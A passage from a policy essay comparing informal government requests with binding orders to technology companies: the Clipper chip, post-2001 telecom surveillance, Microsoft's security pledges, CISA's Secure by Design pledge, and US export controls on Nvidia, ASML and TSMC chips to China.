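3. Combine the parts and use the unit key to decrypt the session key.
4. Use the session key to decrypt the conversation.

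A single unit key was enough to hear both sides of a call, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

In 1994 Blaze found a way around the system. The receiving chip would decrypt a call only after accepting an access field, but it did not have the other telephone's unit key, so it could not check whether the session key inside was real. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which a random block would pass about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) tries. A user could have a computer generate random blocks until one passed. The call would then have the full protection of the NSA's encryption, but an investigator who opened the access field would find nothing useful.

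Blaze had found the flaw using a sample card that the NSA gave him, with permission to publish his results. Some AT&T executives were baffled that an employee would publicise a flaw in the company's product, but Bell Laboratories' management supported him. NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its basic design objective and that the technology remained "strictly voluntary". In July the administration made an "abrupt and significant reversal", according to a New York Times report reposted by Clow (1994) in *NYT Article on Clipper Chip Retreat*.

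### Why the market refused Clipper

Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but it does not explain why customers stayed away from the chip. The flaw let users shut investigators out, so a customer who disliked government access should have found the chip slightly more attractive after Blaze published. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls the discovery the "final death blow" to the chip, but Blaze himself thinks he may only have hastened its end.

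Opposition was strong well before his paper. When NIST asked for public comments in 1993, only two of the 320 it received were positive. In a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. A trade association of 26 large computer companies criticised the plan's economics, and a coalition of companies and privacy groups wrote to President Clinton about the threat to constitutional rights. AT&T belonged to both groups, even though it had agreed to sell the product.

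Buyers had plenty of reasons to hesitate. They had to trust the government with their keys and the NSA with an encryption method it kept secret. A foreign customer would be paying for a telephone that American officials could tap. Cost mattered too, because the chip came from a single supplier while software could increasingly encrypt communications for almost nothing. Blaze thinks the market would have rejected the chip on cost even if the government had solved the trust problems.

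The sales figures support him. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of the devices by early 1996. They came in four versions, two of which had no Clipper chip. The version that offered only Clipper went mainly to government customers. If officials bought all 9,000 devices in Sessions's plan, everyone else bought at most 6,000, including those without the chip. AT&T did not mention Clipper prominently in its sales literature.

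The government then tried to persuade the rest of the industry. In 1995 it proposed to relax export limits for software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that an approved third party held copies of the keys. This was a more valuable offer than a telephone order, but companies would have had to weaken products they hoped to sell all over the world. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes the end of the policy mainly to industry's argument that key escrow would hold back the global growth of American technology companies. That explanation fits what followed, since the administration gradually eased the export rules from 1996 and removed nearly all limits on retail encryption products in 1999.

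AT&T's cooperation therefore had little lasting effect. Officials had changed what the one company they dealt with directly did, but their plan depended on thousands of buyers and competitors that they had offered nothing. The harm they feared was also slow to appear. Blaze reports that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it did not prevent them from recovering evidence in any of the six.

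### Telephone companies after September 2001

The Clinton administration announced Clipper publicly and later invited comments, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration asked telephone companies for help in secret. The NSA wanted records showing who had called whom, and access to international calls and emails when it suspected one party of links to terrorism. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a court order for wiretapping inside the United States, but President Bush authorised the NSA to proceed without one. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times in December 2005.

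Companies had cooperated with intelligence agencies before this. *The evolution of public-private intelligence 'partnerships' during the Global War on Terrorism* attributes the growth of this cooperation after 2001 partly to a political climate that had favoured privatisation since the end of the Cold War. In his study of the legal consequences, *All the President's Spies* (2008), the law professor Jon Michaels described arrangements that often rested on a handshake, without a warrant or subpoena, and argued that this informality was a large part of their appeal to officials. A judge can refuse an agency's request for an order, and the request leaves a record that Congress may later examine. Neither check applies when a company hands over its data voluntarily.

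Michaels also looked at companies outside the telephone industry, such as FedEx, which had given officials access to information about international shipments. Companies had several motives to help. Their executives wanted to prevent another attack, and many companies also held government contracts or needed regulators' approval for their plans. Michaels wanted to make companies part of the oversight system by requiring them to report such arrangements, because no one else outside the government knew about them.

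Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, is the one company known to have refused. In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA call records and that Qwest had not. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that either had a contract with the NSA to supply the records. According to a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, Nacchio asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, learned that it had none and did not want to seek any, and concluded that the request would violate telecommunications privacy law.

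Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by denying it a classified contract. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007, so the claim needs evidence beyond his word. But Qwest did refuse for months without any known formal penalty, which suggests that the other companies could also have asked for a court order.

Companies that had cooperated faced dozens of lawsuits from customers. In July 2008 Congress granted the companies immunity in the FISA Amendments Act. Courts had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. A federal judge dismissed the main group of lawsuits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

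The immunity was fair to companies that had relied on the government's assurances in an emergency. It also weakened the best reason for a company's lawyers to insist on a court order the next time. In the compliance condition, the risk of lawsuits was part of *c*, the cost of complying, and Congress removed that risk retroactively.

The surveillance lasted much longer than the informal arrangements behind it. By early 2007 the administration had placed the programme under orders from the secret surveillance court, and the 2008 act let the government compel companies to help with some foreign intelligence collection. Bulk collection of call records continued under court orders until Congress ended it in 2015.

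### The White House meeting of August 2021

On 25 August 2021, President Biden met the chief executives of Apple, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other large companies to discuss cybersecurity. Russian spies had recently entered federal networks through software made by SolarWinds, and a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. Biden told the executives that private companies ran most of the country's critical infrastructure and that the government could not protect it alone.

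The companies announced their pledges the same day. Google promised $10 billion over five years for security work and said it would train 100,000 Americans in technical skills. Microsoft promised $20 billion over five years, about four times as much per year as it said it had been spending. It also promised $150 million of technical services to help federal, state and local governments improve their defences.

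These sums are weak evidence of influence. Both companies sell security products and would have spent heavily on them anyway. Neither pledge defined which spending counted, and no agency was responsible for checking the totals. Microsoft may really have increased its spending, but it was under constant attack and had good commercial reasons to spend more.

Microsoft's help to federal agencies had clearer effects, some of which served the company very well. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in November 2024 that Microsoft had given agencies free upgrades to its most expensive licences for a limited period and sent consultants to install the added security features. Former employees told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to pay for the upgrades when the free period ended. An agency that had replaced its old security products, retrained its staff and connected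 everything to Microsoft's system would find it costly and risky to switch back. According to these employees, the offer also helped Microsoft displace rival security companies and sell more of its cloud services. Some experts in procurement and competition law doubted that the offer was legal.

Microsoft replied that its only aim had been to answer an urgent request from the administration to protect agencies under attack by foreign states. It said that agencies did not have to buy the upgrades afterwards.

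Both accounts can be true. The agencies probably got better security quickly, as Biden had asked. But in an ordinary purchase, officials would have compared Microsoft's products with its rivals' and asked what they would cost after the first year. Because Microsoft presented its offer as a gift, agencies could skip much of that comparison. A company that volunteers help after a presidential request may also gain influence over the government, because officials who depend on its products will find it harder to threaten the company later.

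### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

A hack revealed in the summer of 2023 showed that agencies had good reason to want the expensive licences. Hackers linked to China had stolen a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to sign digital passes for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, passes signed with that key also opened the email accounts of businesses and government agencies. The hackers read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

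The State Department discovered the intrusion in June, when it noticed something odd in a log that recorded when someone opened a message. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with its premium licence, so an agency with a cheaper licence could have suffered the same theft without being able to detect it.

Microsoft gave more customers detailed logs without charge and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, both changes that critics had wanted. The incident itself, pressure from officials and a public review could each explain these changes, and the dates help distinguish between these explanations.

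| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | CISA and partner agencies publish guidance asking software makers to provide good security logs at no extra charge |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July 2023 | Microsoft announces free access to more logs, after discussions with CISA |
| 11 August 2023 | The Department of Homeland Security announces a review by its Cyber Safety Review Board |
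| January 2024 | Microsoft discloses that Russian hackers have read some of its executives' email |
| 2 April 2024 | The department publishes the board's report |
| 3 May 2024 | Microsoft says that part of its senior leaders' pay will depend on progress in security |

The review cannot have caused the change in logging, because the department announced the review three weeks after the change. CISA had already asked the whole industry for free logs, but Microsoft had not made this concession. The request was the same after the intrusion, but Microsoft's position was much weaker because everyone could see that it had been charging extra for logs that its own failure made necessary. The incident therefore best explains the timing, while CISA's earlier work probably explains why Microsoft chose this remedy. By February 2024 Microsoft was extending the fuller logs to all federal agencies that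 used its auditing service, whatever their licence.

The change to executive pay is better evidence of the review's influence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, could not demand documents or impose penalties, but Microsoft cooperated with it. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the stolen key uncorrected for months, and called on its chief executive and directors to lead the reform. A month later Microsoft announced that it would tie executive pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the report, and that security would decide a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses.

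The Russian intrusion makes this explanation less certain, because it gave the directors another reason to act. The financial effect was also modest. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year because of the security failures and received about $5 million, roughly half what he would otherwise have got, but his total pay rose by 63 per cent to $79 million, mostly in shares.

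In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration dismissed the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees, before the board could check whether Microsoft had kept its promises. The board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks at the time.

### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA tried to get the whole software industry to make similar changes without waiting for each company to have a serious security failure. On 8 May 2024 it launched the Secure by Design pledge with 68 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. Like the previous year's AI safety pledges, it carried no legal penalty for companies that broke it. Each signatory agreed to work towards seven goals within a year of signing.

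| Goal | What the company undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Get more customers to use a second proof of identity besides a password |
| Default passwords | Reduce its products' use of shared factory-set passwords |
| Classes of vulnerability | Make at least one common type of flaw significantly rarer across its products |
| Security patches | Get more customers to install updates |
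| Disclosure policy | Let outsiders test its products in good faith and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit |
| Vulnerability records | Publish accurate and prompt entries in the public catalogue of known flaws |
| Evidence of intrusions | Make it easier for customers to detect and investigate attacks |

By early 2025 more than 250 companies had signed, a large number for a pledge less than a year old, though joining required little of them. The pledge repeatedly called for "measurable" progress but set no common measure. A company could choose its own starting point and report only on the products where it had done well. An outsider can easily check whether a company has published a disclosure policy, but only the company knows how many of its customers installed an update.

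Some signatories did make changes that outsiders could see. In June 2024 Microsoft said it would publish catalogue entries for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act, and Google Cloud made a similar promise that November. Google Cloud also said it would require multi-factor authentication for all its users by the end of 2025. These measures match the pledge closely, but the pledge was only one possible cause. Microsoft was already under pressure from the review board's report. Amazon had announced in October 2023, seven months before it signed, that it would start requiring multi-factor authentication for its most powerful customer accounts.

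The pledge may have helped most by giving security staff inside companies a public deadline to cite when they argued for money or engineers' time. This effect would be difficult to measure from outside.

In April 2025, just before the first signatories reached their deadline, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two senior advisers who had led the work at CISA, announced that they were leaving. The agency lost about a third of its staff that year. Companies could still publish progress reports, but the government had fewer people to read and compare them or to call companies that had stopped reporting. The one-year period had expired by the end of 2025 for every company that signed in 2024, so in 2026 most signatories no longer have a deadline.

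The Trump administration also weakened a formal requirement that had supported the pledge. Under Biden, companies that sold software to federal agencies had to attest that they followed secure development practices, and they could face legal trouble for a false statement. Trump cancelled a planned expansion of the requirement in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what assurances to demand from its suppliers.

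## Warnings and unpublished letters to chipmakers

BIS can stop a chipmaker from selling to an entire country, by published rule or private letter, whereas CISA could only ask software companies to change. Senior officials have also tried warnings and requests, sometimes with the same chipmakers, so chip exports allow a fairly direct comparison of requests and orders.

### How BIS controls a chip

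The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of products that need a licence for export to certain countries. If a chip's specifications put it on the list and the destination requires a licence, the chipmaker applies to BIS for one. The current tests for AI chips come largely from an October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under that rule, officials were to presume that they would refuse applications to send the listed chips to China. For many other countries they were to presume approval, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

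Companies get a chance to object when BIS writes a rule like this. It received 43 public comments on its first AI chip rule, from October 2022, and some commenters complained that it had not properly consulted the industry. BIS replied that delaying the controls by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components.

A private letter avoids that delay. In an "is-informed" letter, BIS tells one company that sales involving named products, customers or destinations now need a licence, even if the products are not on the control list. BIS needs a ground that its regulations already recognise, such as an unacceptable risk that a foreign military will use the product. A recipient that makes a covered sale without a licence violates the export regulations, according to the law firm Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Issues New Guidance Targeting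 Diversion Risks* describes milder "supplier list" letters from BIS, which identify foreign parties that might divert goods to a forbidden user but do not in themselves require a licence.

A company that receives a letter can stop the sales, apply for licences, ask for exemptions, or offer its customers a product that the letter does not cover. Its competitors may not know that the letter exists. The law requires BIS to keep certain company information confidential unless it decides that disclosure is in the national interest, which is probably why it does not publish the letters. The recipient can still disclose its letter, and a publicly traded company may have to.

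Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter September 2022* (2022) said that BIS rarely used these letters. A year later, a lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) was seeing "more and more" of them and complained that they led to unequal treatment. If BIS writes to only one of two rival chipmakers, the other can legally take the customer.

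### The 2022 letter to Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 chip, and the forthcoming H100, to China, Hong Kong and Russia, citing the risk of military use. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that $400 million in sales was at stake that quarter.

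The public learned of the letter because Nvidia reported it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 6 per cent in after-hours trading, according to finanzen.at, a financial news site. The company said the requirement might delay the H100 and force it to move some operations out of China. It asked for exemptions for its own development work and hoped Chinese customers would buy alternative products.

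Six weeks later BIS published the October 2022 rule, which applied to the whole industry. Because of the letter, Nvidia could not rush chips to China before the rule came out.

But the letter also showed Nvidia what it could still sell. It covered any future Nvidia chip that at least matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, so an equally powerful chip with slower connections needed no licence. The October 2022 rule also limited connection speed, and Nvidia designed its next products for China to stay under that limit, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. One of them, the H800, was a slightly modified H100.

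*The H20 Problem*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and a later version for the Chinese market, the H20, according to the same analysis. The letter and the rule stopped unlicensed sales of the named chips but had much less effect on China's ability to train advanced models.

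### Raimondo's warning

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and wrote new tests that covered the H800. On 9 November Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, all designed to stay within the new limits.

The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, responded publicly at a defence forum in California on 2 December, telling chip executives in the audience that national security mattered more than short-term revenue. She then singled out Nvidia. If a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way that let China "do AI", she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia replied that it was following "the government's clear rules" and working with the government to offer compliant products, according to *US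 Commerce Secretary Says Any AI Chips Designed To Circumvent Restrictions* (Zuhair, 2023).

Nvidia went ahead with the H20 and started taking orders in February 2024 at about $12,000 a chip, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. One analyst, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*, estimated sales were growing by 50 per cent a quarter. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, sixteen months after the warning and under a different president, and it changed its mind within months.

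The warning does not seem to have changed the design either. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) listed the H20 while it was still a rumour, with the same computing power and memory as the chip Nvidia later sold. Production started later than Patel and colleagues had expected, but the delay could have had technical causes.

### How the H20 fits under the thresholds

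The October 2023 rule measures a chip in two ways. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Manufacturers usually include the doubling in the operations per second they advertise, so multiplying the advertised figure by the bit length gives the TPP.

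The second measure is performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it because buyers could otherwise have combined several smaller chips to match a restricted one.

Wccftech gives the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give the same result:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

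The H20 uses a cut-down version of the H100's silicon, which has an area of 814 square millimetres according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Its performance density is therefore:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.91

This agrees with the figure of 2.9 in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The rule covers a chip made for data centres if it meets any of four tests.

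| Tier | Test | Result for the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of at least 4,800 | Far below |
| Upper | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Density too low |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP too low by 32, or 1.3 per cent |
| Lower | TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density too low by 0.29, or 9 per cent |

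The H20 came closest to meeting the third test. If it had performed 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second instead of 148 trillion, its TPP would have reached 2,400 and met the test. Nvidia might still have been able to sell it, because the rule let companies export lower-tier chips to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. The H20 fell just below that tier, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS.

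The H100 is far above the limits. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824 and a density of 19.4. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, a large advantage for training a model.

The comparison changes when a company runs a model it has already trained. To write each token, a word or part of one, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The October 2023 thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. Nvidia gave the H20 a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, 19 per cent more than the H100's 3.35, and 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80.

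Suppose a model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time. The chip must read all the parameters to generate each token. The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to do this, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds and can generate up to 57. Patel and colleagues likewise found that one of the new chips for China would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then does more calculations each time it reads the parameters.

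Whether Nvidia defied Raimondo depends partly on what she meant by a chip that lets China "do AI". BIS had written the rule mainly to limit the training of advanced models, and the H20 was much worse for training than the H100. Officials who cared only about training could have seen the H20 as a success for the rule. But anyone who read her words as a promise to control chips designed to fall just under a threshold would have expected her to restrict the H20, and her department did not do so in the rest of her term.

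The warning also gave Nvidia little reason to hold back. In the compliance condition, the cost of complying (*c*) was all the profit Nvidia could make from the H20. If Nvidia ignored her and BIS then controlled the chip, Nvidia would keep what it had already earned and lose only the profit from later sales, some design costs and unsold stock. A threat to ban a product later therefore encourages a company to sell as much as possible first, unless officials can act almost immediately or the company badly needs their goodwill for something else.

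### Requests to the Dutch government and ASML

American officials also tried to stop exports by ASML, a Dutch company that makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. In July 2019, when the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House, the deputy national security adviser raised ASML's plan to sell a $150 million machine to China. The Americans gave Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. Shortly afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence, and the machine stayed in the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

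The Biden administration later made a narrower request of ASML. The Dutch government had agreed to restrict more of the company's machines, but ASML had licences to ship some of them until the restrictions took full effect in January 2024. Late in 2023 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the Dutch government about the shipments. Dutch officials suggested that the Americans contact ASML directly, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *US pushes chipmaker to block sales to China* (2024). US officials then asked ASML to halt some scheduled deliveries immediately, and ASML cancelled them, as Bloomberg Law's *US Pushed Netherlands to Stop ASML China-Bound Chip Machines* (2024) reported.

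ASML denied cancelling the shipments because of an American request, according to New Electronics' *ASML halts export of hi-tech chip-making equipment to China*. It said the Dutch government had partially revoked a licence, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. But ASML also confirmed recent talks with the US government about American export rules. The Americans may have persuaded the Dutch government to revoke the licence, or ASML may have agreed to stop first and received the revocation as legal cover. The sources do not establish the order of events, so this is weaker evidence of a purely voluntary concession than the first reports suggested.

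The request also cost ASML fairly little. Each machine was worth tens of millions of dollars, but the company was going to lose the right to ship these models within weeks anyway.

### Asking and ordering compared

According to a single unnamed source in The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China* (2024), BIS again used a private letter in November 2024, writing to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many other designers. BIS could bind TSMC, a non-American company, because US export rules apply to some goods made abroad with American technology. The letter covered AI chips made for Chinese customers with a 7-nanometre or more advanced process. The Hindu (2024) reported that TSMC told Chinese designers it would suspend these orders from 11 November, the day the restrictions took effect.

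A warning could hardly have solved TSMC's problem. The Institute for Progress reports that Huawei, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, had used shell companies to buy more than two million pieces of silicon for advanced chips. TSMC could have sincerely promised not to supply Huawei and still been deceived. A licence requirement for a whole class of Chinese orders applied whether or not TSMC knew who the real customer was.

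The two letters took effect within days, while Raimondo's warning led to no visible change in what Nvidia sold. The comparison is imperfect because the letters covered specific exports and her warning concerned redesigned chips in general. Outsiders also hear mainly about letters that companies disclose or sources leak, which are likely to be the ones with large effects. Still, both kinds of contact involved Nvidia, less than sixteen months apart. It needed a licence for the A100 as soon as BIS wrote to it, but it sold the H20 for more than a year after Raimondo's warning.

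The requests over ASML's machines fall between these cases. They probably stopped some shipments, but the Dutch government controlled the licences both times and used that power. In 2023 a binding restriction was also only weeks away, so the Americans needed ASML to give up a few deliveries rather than a market. Raimondo, by contrast, was asking Nvidia to give up a new product with no date set for any rule against it.

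## Nvidia's direct contact with President Trump

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, began arguing to him in person that the company should be allowed to sell chips to China. Most of the pressure in this case therefore came from Nvidia, although the White House also wanted things from the company.

The evidence varies in quality. Nvidia reported its licences, sales and losses in financial statements, and Huang answered senators' questions in public in December 2026. Accounts of what happened inside the White House in 2025 mostly come from unnamed sources. Several of the most striking claims come from one congressman, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who told reporters what Huang had said in private.

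### The Mar-a-Lago dinner

Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025. According to Hawkins and Wingrove (2025), the administration was then preparing tariffs on chips and investigating whether DeepSeek had evaded export controls to get Nvidia's products. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for controls on the H20 chip. Chinese companies reportedly bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, evidently because they expected controls.

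On Friday 4 April, Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, that reportedly cost $1 million a head. The following Wednesday, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House had paused its planned limits on the H20. Two unnamed sources said officials had worked on the limits for months and could have imposed them that week. One of them said the White House changed course after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. Another account, first reported by the Wall Street Journal in August 2025, credits Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump. Feng and Allyn did not mention him.

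They did not know whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. A third unnamed person gave a different reason for the delay: BIS had lost many of the senior staff who write export controls.

The pause was short in any case. Nvidia (2025) says the government told it on 9 April, the day Feng and Allyn's report appeared, that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had promised to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, far less than the reported $16 billion in Chinese purchases, so many of those purchases were probably orders it never filled.

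The White House may have paused the limits and then changed its mind again within days, or the sources may have been describing a plan that others in the government had already overruled. Either way, the dinner is poor evidence that access works, though people often cite it. Huang also disputes the price. When a senator raised the dinner in 2026, he replied that he had been in Florida to receive an award, that Trump had invited him and that he "did not pay a million dollars for dinner", according to Scripps News' *'You sold out your country'*.

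### The July reversal

Huang visited Trump at the White House again on 10 July 2025. A few days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Neither side disclosed what the two men had discussed, but The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025) concluded that Huang had "without question" made one or more deals with Trump. Nvidia said only that Huang had reaffirmed the company's support for the president's efforts to create jobs, build AI infrastructure and bring manufacturing back to the United States.

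This is better evidence of influence than the dinner. The government had refused something specific, Huang met Trump, who could overrule that decision, and the refusal ended within a week. But the United States was also negotiating with China over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the H20 was part of that bargain. Trump may have granted Huang's request because he wanted something to offer China.

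Huang called China a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia, according to *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025). The company was also losing sales to Chinese chipmakers, so his most frequent argument was that export controls gave the market to Nvidia's competitors without slowing Chinese AI.

### A licence with a price

In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and its American rival AMD give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from their licensed chip sales in China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down.

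The government wanted 15 per cent of revenue, which would be a larger share of profit. An H20 sold for about $12,000, so the government would receive $1,800. If the chip cost $5,000 to make and sell (an invented figure), Nvidia's profit would fall from $7,000 to $5,200, or by 26 per cent. That was still much better than no sale, which was the alternative while BIS required a licence.

A US official told KVIA, a television station, that the payment let the administration keep control of exports and raise money. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the money did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed to national security, and that if they posed none, Nvidia should be allowed to sell them without paying the government. The payment is hard to defend as compensation for accepting a small risk, like an ordinary tax on a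 harmful product, because such a tax works by discouraging sales, while this arrangement gave the government a reason to want more of them.

Trade lawyers raised two objections to the deal. The first is that the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo rather than on the harbour services the exporter used. A charge based on a percentage of revenue has the same defect. The second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with an export licence application.

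The government could reply that the payment was a voluntary contract, but this seems weak, since Nvidia could not lawfully sell the chips without a licence that the government controlled. A better reply is that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped directly to China never leaves an American state, though this does not help with the ban on licence fees.

No court had a chance to review the arrangement, partly because the government never wrote it down as a rule. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors at the end of August that officials had not published any regulation (Fortune, 2025). In its filing, Nvidia described only an "expectation" among officials that they would receive the money. It also warned that such a demand could raise costs, lead to litigation and strengthen competitors who did not have to pay, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia warns Trump's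 demand for 15% H20 revenue cut risks litigation*. Nvidia was the obvious company to challenge the demand in court, but it wanted the licences more. Facebook had much the same reason not to sue the officials who pressed it in 2021.

### China declines to buy

By August, Nvidia had a promise from the president and licences for a few of its Chinese customers, but it sold no H20s to China that quarter. According to a Wall Street Journal extract in Law in Action's *Nvidia CEO Has a Magic Needle*, China's cybersecurity regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and cited American lawmakers who wanted a law requiring tracking technology in advanced chips sold abroad. The proposal was meant to make exports safer, but it gave Beijing a reason, or an excuse, to discourage them.

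Nvidia said in August that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. By November it had earned about $50 million under the licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Kress said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). The total later reached about $60 million, just over 1 per cent of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in its last quarter of unrestricted sales. The government's 15 per cent share of the $60 million would be about $9 million.

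### The H200

Huang responded by asking for permission to sell a better chip. Trump did not approve exports to China of the best ones, Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. Several of his senior advisers, including Lutnick and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, opposed those exports in November 2025, according to TipRanks's summary of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

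On 3 December Huang met Trump and discussed export controls. The same day he held a closed meeting, which excluded Democrats, with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees those controls. One senator called the meeting a healthy discussion, but another, John Kennedy of Louisiana, remained sceptical. Huang told reporters that China would no longer accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips it could, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

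Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a far larger concession than the one in July. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so it far exceeds both the H20 and the limits in the 2023 rule.

This time the government wanted 25 per cent. Trump said he had told Chinese President Xi Jinping about the plan and that Xi had responded positively. On the same day, the Justice Department announced an operation against people who smuggled the same chip to China, according to 陳 in *美參議員要求黃仁勳與商務部長作證 說明對華出口H200晶片決策*. The White House press secretary defended the plan and said every chip would undergo a security check in the United States before it went to China.

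Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect its money. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200, but exempted chips imported for American data centres and some other domestic uses. A chip made in Taiwan would enter the United States for testing, incur the tariff and then leave for China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows duties on imports, so this design was much easier to defend legally than the 15 per cent deal. A challenger could still call it an export tax in disguise, since the exemptions meant that the tariff fell mainly on chips that were about to be re-exported.

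Some Republicans objected to the decision itself. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 12 December to ask for the evidence behind it. Press reports had said Trump based the decision partly on recent improvements in Huawei's AI chips. Moolenaar argued that those gains came from silicon Huawei had bought through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories. He feared that the sales would throw away an advantage just as the controls were working, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

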